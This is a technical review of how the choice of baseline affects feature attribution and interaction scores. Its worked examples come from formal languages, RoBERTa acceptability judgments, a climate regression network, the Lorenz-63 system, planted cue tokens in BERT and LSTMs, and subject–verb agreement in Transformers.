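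Integrated Hessians applies IG twice to measure how much one element contributes to another element's IG score. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, both IG scores are ½. Applying IG again splits each score into ¼ for the element itself and ¼ for its interaction with the other element. Neither element has any effect alone, so the whole output is an interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) criticizes Integrated Hessians for leaking interactions into individual effects in this way. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair the full score of 1.

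The average relative rank measures how highly a method ranks the pairs that the grammar links. For each linked pair $(i,j)$, it takes the rank of $j$ among the scores in row $i$, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest, and divides by $n-1$:

$$\text{ARR}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{n-1}$$

$P$ is the set of linked pairs. A random ranking has an average rank of $(n-1)/2$, so the random control scores about 0.5. The measure uses only the order of the scores, so a perfect 1 doesn't mean that their sizes are correct. Reversing the sign of every score turns a result of $r$ into $1-r$ if there are no ties.

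### Opposite verdicts on the identity rule

For the identity rule, Jumelet and Zuidema used 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols and reported three baselines. The first is all zeros. For the other two, they averaged the scores over sampled baselines, using well-formed strings for one and corrupted strings for the other.

| Baseline | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Archipelago | Integrated Hessians |
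|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

No method is perfect with a zero baseline. The Hessian, a squared second derivative that needs no baseline, scores 0.93, higher than any method with a zero baseline.

Archipelago scores perfectly and Integrated Hessians does worse than random when the baselines are corrupted strings, but their ranking reverses when the baselines are well-formed strings. Two researchers who each tried only one of these baselines could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method to use, even on the same network.

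The string aabcb shows how this can happen. The table gives its scores under one baseline of each kind, for a network that outputs exactly 0 or 1.

| Score | Pair | Baseline bbcac | Baseline bccac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation, as printed | First and second | 0 | 1 |
| | First and third | 1 | 1 |
| Archipelago's formula | First and second | 0 | 1 |
| | First and third | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | First and second | 2 | 1 |
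| | First and third | 0 | 0 |

Inserting aa into the corrupted baseline bccac makes it well-formed, so Archipelago's formula gives the linked pair a score of 1. Inserting aa into bbcac replaces one matching pair with another, so the score is 0. If Archipelago also gives 0 to pairs it has not grouped together, the linked pair ties with them, and its rank depends on how the program orders ties. This may explain the 0.24, since a program that ranks tied symbols by position would put the first two at the bottom.

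The Shapley interaction index avoids this problem because it also uses inputs in which only one of the two symbols comes from the baseline. The mismatch in those inputs reveals the link whether or not the baseline is well-formed.

Integrated Hessians has a weaker signal with corrupted baselines. If each symbol is a one-hot vector and the network computes the dot product of the first two (1 if they match, 0 if they don't), the score for the linked pair is a quarter of the dot product of their changes from baseline to input. Averaged over all possible beginnings, the score is ⅓ for well-formed baselines and 1/12 for corrupted ones. Irregularities along the path can more easily hide a signal four times smaller, but this doesn't explain why the result falls as low as 0.31.

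### The sign of group ablation

The printed formula for group ablation cannot produce the published result of 1.00 on a network that follows the rule. With well-formed baselines, replacing the first two symbols together never changes the output, so their score is 0. Replacing the first and third changes the output whenever the new first symbol differs from the old one, which happens two-thirds of the time. The linked pair therefore has the lowest score in its row, and the average relative rank should be 0.

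With the sign reversed, the average relative rank is 1, as published. The most likely explanation is that the code subtracts in the opposite order. Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), prints the same formula and results. Formulas and software sometimes differ in this field. For example, Lee and colleagues found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

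A reversed sign doesn't explain the 0.53 for corrupted baselines. With these baselines, replacing both symbols always breaks the match, so the linked pair scores 1 and the other pairs in its row average ⅔. The average relative rank should be 1 with the printed sign and 0 with the reversed one.

The sign also changes what a high score means. With the printed sign, a high score means that replacing two symbols damages the string. With the reversed sign, it means that two symbols can change together without damage. This is a reasonable test for agreement between them, but it no longer extends occlusion.

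### Eight baselines for brackets

The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema used 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets and created corrupted strings by changing one bracket to any of the other three symbols. Each linked pair is an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it.

| Baseline | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Archipelago | Integrated Hessians |
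|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.466 | 0.591 |
| Swapped bracket type | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.837 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.250 | 0.723 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.554 | 0.665 |
| Independent draws | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.881 | – | – |
| Independent draws by position | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.906 | – | – |
| Joint draws | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.952 | – | – |
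| Observational | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.991 | – | – |

The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice between the two Shapley indices. The Shapley interaction index is barely better than random with a baseline of zeros, but perfect when the baseline swaps the brackets.

The swapped baseline replaces every round bracket with a square one and vice versa, while opening brackets stay opening. For the input `([])`, the baseline is `[()]`. Replacing the outer pair gives `[[]]` and replacing the inner pair gives `(())`, both well-formed. Replacing the two opening brackets gives `[(])`, which is not well-formed. Linked brackets are therefore the only two that can be replaced together while keeping the string well-formed. On an ideal network, the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 for each linked pair in this string and 1/3 for every other pair.

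To design this swap, a researcher must already know which symbols correspond and that swapping them preserves the grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that no comparable swap exists for English words. A researcher who knew a language's rules well enough to construct one would have less need for an attribution method to discover those rules.

Sampling well-formed strings requires less knowledge, but their brackets can pair different positions from those in the input. If the baseline for ([]) is ()[], replacing the outer pair with the baseline's symbols gives ([]], which is malformed even though the two replaced brackets match in the input. This can't happen with the identity rule, because the linked symbols are always the first two.

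A third language, made up of palindromes, supports this explanation. In each string, the first symbol corresponds to the last, the second to the second-last, and so on. With well-formed baselines, group ablation and the Shapley interaction index both scored 1.000, and the Shapley–Taylor index scored 0.999. All three scored slightly below 0.5 with zeros as the baseline.

Independent draws do worse than joint draws on brackets because they rarely preserve the link between two brackets. Two brackets drawn at random from the four types form a matching pair in the right order only one time in eight. Joint draws preserve more of the structure because they take all the missing brackets from the same training string.

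The observational baseline is closest to the swap, but it also uses the grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema generated the language up to a certain length and sampled strings that overlapped with the symbols still present. Some of the structure in the scores may therefore come from the sampling rather than the network. If every sample completed the string correctly, a perfect network that outputs only 0 or 1 would output 1 each time, and all interactions would be zero. The score of 0.989 must come from small differences in the network's confidence, from samples that fit only partly, or from corrupted strings in the sample.

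Archipelago stays near or below 0.5 with all four of its baselines, probably because of its grouping stage. In a well-formed string, breaking two links does no more damage than breaking one, so even brackets that don't belong together interact. If Archipelago puts all the brackets into one set, they all receive the same score.

In Jumelet and Zuidema's results, Archipelago and Integrated Hessians are each perfect on the identity rule with one of the two sampled baselines. This is more favourable than the paper's conclusion that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions.

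### What perfect accuracy proves

Perfect accuracy shows that a network has learned the identity rule, but not that it has learned the bracket rules. A well-formed string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type, and changing a single bracket always makes them unequal. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by comparing these counts and ignoring the order of the brackets. LSTMs are good at counting, so one could realistically learn to do this.

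The LSTM had probably learned which brackets belong together, and the attribution results are better evidence of this than the accuracy. A network that only counted brackets would accept [(]), because it contains one bracket of each kind. So with the swapped baseline, it would treat the two opening brackets of ([]) as a pair that can change together, just like the outer pair. Such ties would make the LSTM's average relative rank of 1.000 very unlikely.

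This argument depends on one baseline giving an almost perfect result. If the researchers had tested only the zero baseline, they could not have told whether the method had failed or the network had learned a shortcut. Hao's hand-set bracket network avoids this uncertainty because its stack is known.

Another limitation is that each corrupted training string had only one changed symbol, whereas the Shapley indices evaluate strings with many changed symbols. This may be why a similar swap for palindromes gave only 0.933 on the Shapley interaction index, even though that swap also preserves the grammar.

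### From brackets to English

To see whether these results carried over to natural language, Jumelet and Zuidema applied four of the methods to a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The model's Matthews correlation with the correct labels, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was about 0.70. They limited sentences to 14 tokens to compute the Shapley indices exactly, which takes up to $2^{14}=16{,}384$ combinations of present and absent tokens.

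The linked pairs came from a dependency parse, which connects each word to the word it depends on, such as "the" to "sugar" in "the sugar". The random replacement words came from counts over 100,000 sentences of Google Books text.

| Method | Zero | Padding token | Independent draws | Joint draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
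| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The zero baseline gives the best result here for three of the four methods, although it did poorly on brackets. Joint draws, which did well on brackets, reduce group ablation to the level of the random control. This may be because replacing almost any two words with random ones makes a sentence unacceptable, so group ablation can't distinguish between pairs.

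Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that the zero vector is a more neutral value among RoBERTa's embeddings. The results don't establish this, because the parse is not a ground truth for the network. RoBERTa may judge acceptability partly by other relations between words, and a method that reported those relations accurately would score lower.

The random control is also too easy to beat in this test, because words tend to be close to the words they depend on. Group ablation with padding scored 0.93 on the sentence "I mixed the sugar into the butter". For the same sentence, ranking the other words by their distance from each word gives an average relative rank of about 0.72 under the usual parse. That is close to the best averages in the table, and it uses no information from the network. One sentence can't establish the average for the dataset, but results of 0.70 to 0.76 should be compared with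 distance-based scores as well as random ones.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured how interactions between two tokens vary with distance in BERT and GPT-2. It used a padding token as the baseline and took second differences while keeping all other tokens in place. Interactions weakened as the tokens got farther apart. At equal distances, tokens closer in the parse still tended to interact more strongly, especially in BERT. This suggests that pairwise scores reflect some syntax, but that tests ignoring distance will overestimate how much.

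Results also fell as sentences got longer. For group ablation with padding, the Spearman correlation between sentence length and average relative rank was −0.38. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to the larger number of words that could outrank the correct one. But the decline must have another cause, because the measure divides each rank by $n-1$, so random scores would average about 0.5 at any length.

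### The attribution generalisation problem

Jumelet and Zuidema ask whether a method that is accurate on a small artificial task is also accurate on a large language model, which they call the "attribution generalisation problem". They offer two interpretations of their results. The artificial tasks may not predict how well a method works on RoBERTa, or they may predict it correctly while RoBERTa relies less on the parse than expected. Their experiment can't distinguish these, because the baselines, the task, the size of the network and the certainty of the ground truth all changed at once.

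Later algorithms compute interactions much faster. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm, SPEX, as the first robust one to handle about 1,000 elements. These algorithms exploit the fact that only a few of the possible interactions in a Transformer tend to be large. *SPEX* (2025) compares its method with the Shapley–Taylor index, among others. Faster computation removes the 14-token limit, but researchers still have to choose a baseline.

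Raw attention weights don't seem to be a low-compute substitute for Shapley interaction values. In a preliminary analysis of selected sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between the two. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein compare explanations based on single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, which researchers had previously studied separately.

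In his thesis, Jumelet writes that the focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal", because methods that examine a network's internal components have advanced considerably since he began the study in 2021. He also describes a way to narrow the gap between brackets and English. He and Zuidema derived a grammar with 2.5 million rules from parsed books and used it to generate 7.5 million sentences, so the true probability of every word is known. They trained language models on them and showed that the models' internal states encode parts of speech from the grammar. Jumelet calls testing feature interactions on such models a natural next step.

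## Changing the reference state in regression tasks

On the formal languages, the grammar determined which baselines gave the right answer. A regression model, which predicts a quantity such as temperature, often has several sensible baselines, each giving a different correct explanation of the same prediction.

### One climate prediction, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 80 runs of a climate model, CESM2, covering the years 1850 to 2100. The runs follow the same scenario for greenhouse gases and other outside influences but differ in their chance variations. The network receives a map of one year's average temperatures from a single run, divided into 10,512 grid cells. It predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 runs, so it has to pick out the warming that the runs share and ignore chance variations such as El Niño.

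The network has only two hidden layers, with eight and five units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068 °C. For the 2022 map from one of the runs, it predicted 15.4 °C. They explained this prediction with IG and Deep SHAP, using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? |
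| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | Which regions made 2022 cooler than 2025? |
| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Which regions made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? |

With the zero baseline, the high scores lie mainly between 55°S and 55°N. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0 °C. This inference is weak because, in a nearly linear network, a cell's score is roughly its weight times its temperature, so warm regions get high scores even if every cell has the same weight.

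We learn more about the network from the 1850–1880 baseline. The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have high scores, while the high latitudes have scores near zero, although they warmed a great deal. A negligible score despite a large change in the input means that the average gradient there is small. The strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map also barely appears in the scores, so the average gradient is small there too. A network that had learned the task should ignore this pattern, because El Niño occurs at different times in different runs.

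The 2070–2100 baseline highlights many of the same regions as the 1850–1880 baseline, but with negative scores. Suppose the warming after 2022 had the same pattern as the warming before it and was twice as large, which would fit the sums of 1.3 and −2.6. In a linear model, each score would then be −2 times its counterpart, and the two maps would have a correlation of −1 even though they highlight the same regions.

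IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline, probably because the network is small and the task nearly linear. But Mamalakis and colleagues could not report a correlation with the correct attribution, because it isn't known for this experiment, so both methods could be wrong even though they agree.

The same researchers had also built a regression benchmark with known contributions, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes. Its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so an input's IG attribution and Shapley value both equal the change in its function between its baseline value and its actual value. Because the inputs don't interact, the benchmark can't test how the methods divide the effect of an interaction.

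### A chaotic system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* derives reference attributions for a system whose variables do interact. Lorenz-63 is a simplified model of convection with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state circles chaotically around two lobes and switches between them. Near the crossing between the lobes, a tiny change can send the state to the other lobe. The researchers trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which takes 25 steps of a numerical solver. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

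The reference attributions come from the equations, not from the network. Differentiating the equations shows how a small error $\delta$ in the state grows:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\begin{pmatrix}-\sigma&\sigma&0\\ \rho-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\beta\end{pmatrix}\delta$$

Solving this along the trajectory gives a matrix $J$, whose entry $J_{ji}$ is the rate at which forecast variable $j$ changes with initial variable $i$. Weather forecasters call this the tangent-linear model. Putting $J$ in place of the network's gradient in three standard formulas gives three references. In them, $s_i$ is the $i$-th variable of the state $s$, and $s'$ is the baseline:

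$$J_{ji}(s),\qquad s_i\,J_{ji}(s),\qquad (s_i-s'_i)\int_0^1J_{ji}\big(s'+\alpha(s-s')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The first matches saliency, the second matches gradient × input and LRP, and the third matches IG and SHAP. The study compared seven methods at 500 states: saliency, gradient × input, LRP with three rules, IG and exact Shapley values.

Each family of methods agreed most closely with its own reference. With one LRP rule excluded, the magnitudes of the scores correlated with those of the matching reference at 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference was for another family. Using a single reference would therefore have made most of the methods look poor.

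The signed correlation between saliency and the gradient × input group was close to zero, from −0.08 to 0.02. The symmetry of the Lorenz equations largely explains this. Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ turns one valid trajectory into another on the opposite lobe. The gradient of the forecast $x$ with respect to the initial $x$ is the same for both trajectories, but multiplying it by the initial $x$ gives scores with opposite signs. For the inputs $x$ and $y$, the products of the saliency and gradient × input scores therefore cancel between the lobes, even if both scores are exact.

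Scores matched the sign of another family's reference in 65% to 76% of cases. The study's explanation, that the equations fix the sign of each entry of $J$, is wrong because the matrix above contains $x$, $y$ and $\rho-z$, which all change sign as the state moves.

### How far IG and SHAP agree

With the mean state as a shared baseline, IG and SHAP gave similar attributions, and both ranked $y$ as the most important input overall. The equations suggest a reason for the similarity, since in one small time step the state changes only by terms such as $x$ and $xy$, which multiply at most two variables. For such functions, IG and the Shapley value are equal with any fixed baseline, because both give each variable half of a pair's joint effect.

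The methods first differ in the second step, where terms such as $x^2z$ appear. At $x=z=1$ with a zero baseline, IG gives ⅔ to $x$ and ⅓ to $z$, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. A shared baseline therefore removes one cause of disagreement but doesn't guarantee that the scores match.

Changing the baseline affected the scores much more. With the mean state as the baseline, IG scores were roughly similar across the two lobes. With an extreme state on the left lobe, scores were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe.

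The researchers also tried SHAP with a local baseline, filling in missing variables from real states near the one being explained. The resulting pattern resembled saliency. Each score is approximately the gradient times the state's distance from the average of its neighbours, so a state at that average would score almost zero, however large the gradient.

### The hidden baseline in gradient × input and LRP

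Gradient × input has no setting for a baseline but implies one of zero, as in the weighted sum, and what zero represents depends on how the researcher prepared the data. Networks often receive standardized inputs, $u=(z-m)/s$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. The chain rule then gives

$$u\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}=\frac{z-m}{s}\cdot s\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=(z-m)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

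Standardizing the data changes the baseline from zero to the mean. In the original Lorenz variables, zero is a state the system never reaches once it settles into its usual motion.

This also affects how to interpret the study's groups. The network was trained on standardized data, where the mean baseline for IG and SHAP is zero, according to the study. If gradient × input was applied to the same standardized data, all these methods had the same baseline. The gap between the two groups would then come from using the gradient at a single point instead of averaging over a path or over combinations of inputs.

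In LRP, the baseline depends on the rule and can differ from unit to unit. For example, a unit that receives contributions of 3 and −1 has an output of 2. The table shows how three rules divide a relevance of 2, ignoring the small stabilizing constant in the first rule.

| Rule | Relevance of the two inputs | Contributions at the implied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, which divides in proportion to the contributions | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
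| LRP-γ with γ = 1, which doubles positive contributions before dividing | 2.4, −0.4 | 0.6, −0.6 |
| LRP-α1β0, which counts only positive contributions | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |

In each row, an input's relevance is its actual contribution minus its contribution at the implied baseline, where the unit's output is zero. The baseline implied by LRP-α1β0 keeps the negative input at its actual value, so that input never receives relevance. This is a serious defect in regression, where it often matters which inputs lowered the prediction.

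The choice of LRP rule had a large effect on the attributions for the Lorenz network. With LRP-ε in every layer, their signed correlation with gradient × input was 0.95. Switching one layer to LRP-α1β0 reduced it to 0.68.

### Accurate forecasts and inaccurate gradients

A mismatch with the physical reference doesn't prove that an attribution method is wrong. Saliency is the network's exact gradient, so any difference between saliency and $J$ comes from the network. A network can have small prediction errors but large gradient errors. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a perfect forecast changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its gradient by up to 1. With $x$ as the only input, IG would change by at most 0.02, because the added gradient mostly cancels out along the path.

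The Lorenz results fit this explanation. For six of the seven methods, scores were further from their matching reference in the stable lobes, where the network forecasts best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well with the wrong gradients. The study also cites a comparison of GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, with a conventional weather model. GraphCast's gradients overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten.

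The physical references therefore accurately describe the equations, but describe the network only indirectly. They are best suited to checking what the network has learned. To test the attribution methods alone, a researcher could apply them to the numerical solver, whose gradients are known.

### Reporting the baseline

Since different baselines give different correct scores, Sarpong and Commey call baseline dependence "the correct behaviour" unless a researcher fails to state the baseline or presents the scores as the only valid ones. Their checklist also asks for the source and the number of samples when a baseline is drawn from a distribution.

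When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking the baseline and the definition of an absent feature. They also recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and measuring the approximation error of each.

This is sound advice, and the climate example supports it, but a reported baseline can still be a bad one. In the colour-counting test by Zhang and colleagues, a black baseline activated channels that real images never use, and stating that the baseline was black would not have made the scores meaningful. A researcher can also report one baseline without saying how many others they tried first.

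To show how strongly scores can depend on the baseline, Sarpong and Commey write that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed IG with a zero baseline and IG with a mean baseline disagreeing on the sign of most features. The 2020 paper contains no such result. Its heatmaps show absolute values, which have no sign, and it uses the mean only to fill in deleted pixels, never as a baseline for IG.

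The claim could still be true of some data. In a linear model with positive inputs, moving the baseline from zero to the mean reverses the sign of the attribution for every input below its mean. If the inputs follow an exponential distribution, about 63% of them are below the mean.

Sturmfels and colleagues do show that IG can't highlight anything that matches its baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. In their medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but it would get a score of zero with a zero baseline.

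### Choosing a baseline by rule

Morasso and colleagues want a rule for choosing the baseline. For a two-class classifier, they require a baseline on the decision boundary, where the network gives both classes equal probability. It should also resemble the training data and be the closest such point to the input being explained.

Their search starts at a data point and moves towards a random example of the class that the network currently considers less likely. The step gets smaller as the probability approaches ½, and the search stops at ½. An optional factor shrinks later steps to prevent loops. With this factor, the search can stall away from the boundary because the steps shrink to almost nothing wherever it is, although Morasso and colleagues argue that it can stop only on the boundary.

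A linear classifier shows how the rule affects the scores. Suppose the evidence for the positive class is $2x_1-x_2$, and the boundary is where this equals zero. For the input (3, 1), the evidence is 5. All three baselines in the table lie on the boundary.

| Baseline | IG scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6, −1) | 5 |
| (1, 2), the closest | (4, 1) | 5 |
| (2, 4) | (2, 3) | 5 |

The network is equally undecided at each baseline, but the scores differ in sign and in order. This is a problem for Mamalakis and colleagues' view that one baseline without any signal should be enough for classification. More than one baseline can lie on the boundary, so Morasso and colleagues need to require the closest one.

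Under that requirement, $x_i-x'_i$ is proportional to $w_i$, because the shortest line from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the weights. The score is then proportional to $w_i^2$, so every score for the predicted class is positive or zero, and the ratios between scores are the same for every input. A positive score no longer shows whether raising a feature would help or hurt. Morasso and colleagues recognize this and recommend examining the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately.

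In tests on synthetic data with two classes, the search found the same boundary as an exact method on the two datasets with two features. The closest baseline gave positive scores in the paper's examples. Positive scores follow from the geometry, so these results support the search more than they support the choice of baseline.

The rule doesn't carry over directly to regression, which has no decision boundary. In the climate task, the average map for 1850–1880 is a better baseline for a question about warming since those years. A researcher could instead set a threshold, such as 14.1 °C, and use the closest map at which the network predicts it, but a linear network's scores would then be proportional to its squared weights and wouldn't reflect the actual warming.

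### Averaging over baselines

Another remedy is to average over many baselines, as Gradient SHAP does, so that the scores are less sensitive to any single one. On images, averaging over the training data also solves the killer whale problem, because few training images match the input at any given pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the researcher still has to choose the distribution of baselines, and that the scores need more samples to converge.

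Lower sensitivity is not always desirable. Averaging the four climate explanations would give scores that sum to 3.45 °C, the difference between the prediction for 2022 and the average output at the four baselines. That comparison is not useful because it mixes a frozen planet, the nineteenth century, one nearby year and the end of this century. Averaging makes sense when the baselines are interchangeable examples of the same reference state, such as different runs of the climate model for the same year.

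### Why faithfulness scores don't settle the choice

One common test of faithfulness cannot identify the best baseline for the linear classifier above. The test replaces some inputs with their baseline values and checks whether the output changes by the sum of their scores. Replacing the first input lowers the evidence by 6, 4 or 2, depending on the baseline, and each change equals the first input's score for that baseline. All three explanations therefore get a perfect result, although one ranks the first input higher and another ranks the second higher.

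The test evaluates each explanation relative to the baseline used to produce it, so the result can stay the same even when a new baseline greatly changes the attribution scores. The test can reveal a faulty approximation or a method that mishandles interactions, but it can't distinguish between baselines in a linear model.

Using the same replacement for every explanation produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the replacement, as in the deletion tests by Picard and colleagues. Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 images, for which they had no ground truth. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did well when the test removed the highest-scoring pixels. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which baseline was best.

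## Planted cues and agreement tests in trained language models

The parse that Jumelet and Zuidema compared with RoBERTa's scores may not describe what RoBERTa uses. A researcher can get firmer ground truth by planting a cue in ordinary text and training a language model on that text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did this with LSTMs and BERT.

### Cue tokens in reviews and comments

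Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and built three kinds of cue:

- Single token: one of two new tokens gives the label.
- Token in context: the same tokens give the label only if a third new token also appears.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

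A program makes each synthetic example by inserting the cue at random positions in a real text and replacing the text's label with the one the cue determines. The training data mix these examples with real texts. Some real texts contain a single token from a two-token cue and keep their original label, so the network can't predict the label from that token alone.

Two checks establish that a network uses the cue. First, the network should be almost perfect on a test set of synthetic examples after training on the mixed data. All the networks trained this way scored at least 99.7%. Second, a network trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on the same test set, which would show that the rest of the text can't explain the first network's accuracy.

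The measure is precision among the top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the cue. The table shows averages over the three datasets. Each cell gives figures for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. A random ranking of the LSTM's inputs scores between 0.03 and 0.06.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.77, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.99 |
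| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.37, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 0.60, 0.87 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.43 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.43 |
| IG, special-token baseline | 1.00, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.57, 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.75, 0.75 |

The special token is the unknown-word token in the LSTM and the mask token in BERT. The L2 norm is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

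Gradient × input, which passed the LSTM arithmetic tests, also does well on LSTMs here but poorly on BERT. The gradient norm does well on BERT but poorly on LSTMs, where its precision of about 0.5 for two-token cues means that it typically finds only one of the two tokens.

The better baseline for IG on LSTMs depends on the dataset. With the token-in-context cue, the unknown-word baseline scores higher on short reviews (0.88 to 0.72), and the zero baseline scores higher on toxic comments (0.95 to 0.71). On BERT, the mask baseline is better overall, but IG still scores lower than LIME and the gradient norm.

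### Why some scores vanish in BERT

The mean of the gradient's entries is a poor score because positive and negative entries cancel, and in BERT they should cancel completely. After adding the position vectors, BERT applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every entry of the embedding therefore doesn't change the output, so the gradient's entries must sum to zero, and any nonzero mean is rounding error.

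Rescaling the whole vector before normalization changes nothing either, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A simpler function with the same property is

$$f(x)=\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}}$$

At (3, 4) its value is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The gradient's norm is 0.16, but gradient × input is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The output is also 0.6 at every other point on the line from zero to the input, so a program that averages the gradient along this line gets an IG total of zero. The output changes only at the start of the path, where the program misses the change, as in Hao's bracket network.

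This probably explains the BERT results, if the researchers took gradients with respect to the vectors just before normalization. Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline have the same precision to two decimal places for all nine combinations of cue and dataset, whether IG uses 100 or 1,000 steps. The two methods differ on LSTMs, which lack this normalization step.

Rounding errors tend to be largest for the token with the largest gradient, but their sign is arbitrary. This also fits the results for single-token cues in short reviews, where gradient × input ranks the cue first 29% of the time. The cue's mean rank is 17, so when it isn't first, it ranks about 23rd on average, near the bottom of such a short text. Ranking by absolute value might have found the cue far more often.

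A mask baseline avoids the problem because the path from the mask vector to the token changes the vector's direction as well as its length. When IG explains the probability instead of the logit (the score before conversion to a probability), its precision on BERT with the mask baseline falls to 0.52, 0.41 and 0.44. The gradient of a probability is largest where the network is undecided, so the attributions mainly reflect that part of the path.

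LIME's results also depend on the replacement token. For the token-in-context cue in short reviews, its precision on BERT is 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning exposes BERT to unknown-word tokens but not mask tokens, a problem Hase and colleagues had described.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Subject–verb agreement provides a test without planted tokens. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. In their 2025 comparison of methods for Transformers, Arras and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which one to four nouns between the subject and the verb differ from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does here. A parser identified the subject, which served as the ground truth. Removing unsuitable sentences left 28,786.

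They explained the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form, which removes anything that makes both forms more likely. They scored only sentences where the model chose the right form. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
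| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random control | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit splits the final vector into contributions from each of the model's layers. It traces the attention layers' contributions back to the input tokens but leaves the feed-forward layers' contributions where they arose. Like LRP, it treats attention weights as constants, whereas AttnLRP also passes relevance back through them to the queries and keys.

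No method is best on all three model families, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The gradient norm, which was nearly perfect on BERT with planted cues, ties for first on BERT base but barely beats random on Llama. Gradient × input does slightly worse than random on GPT-2 small.

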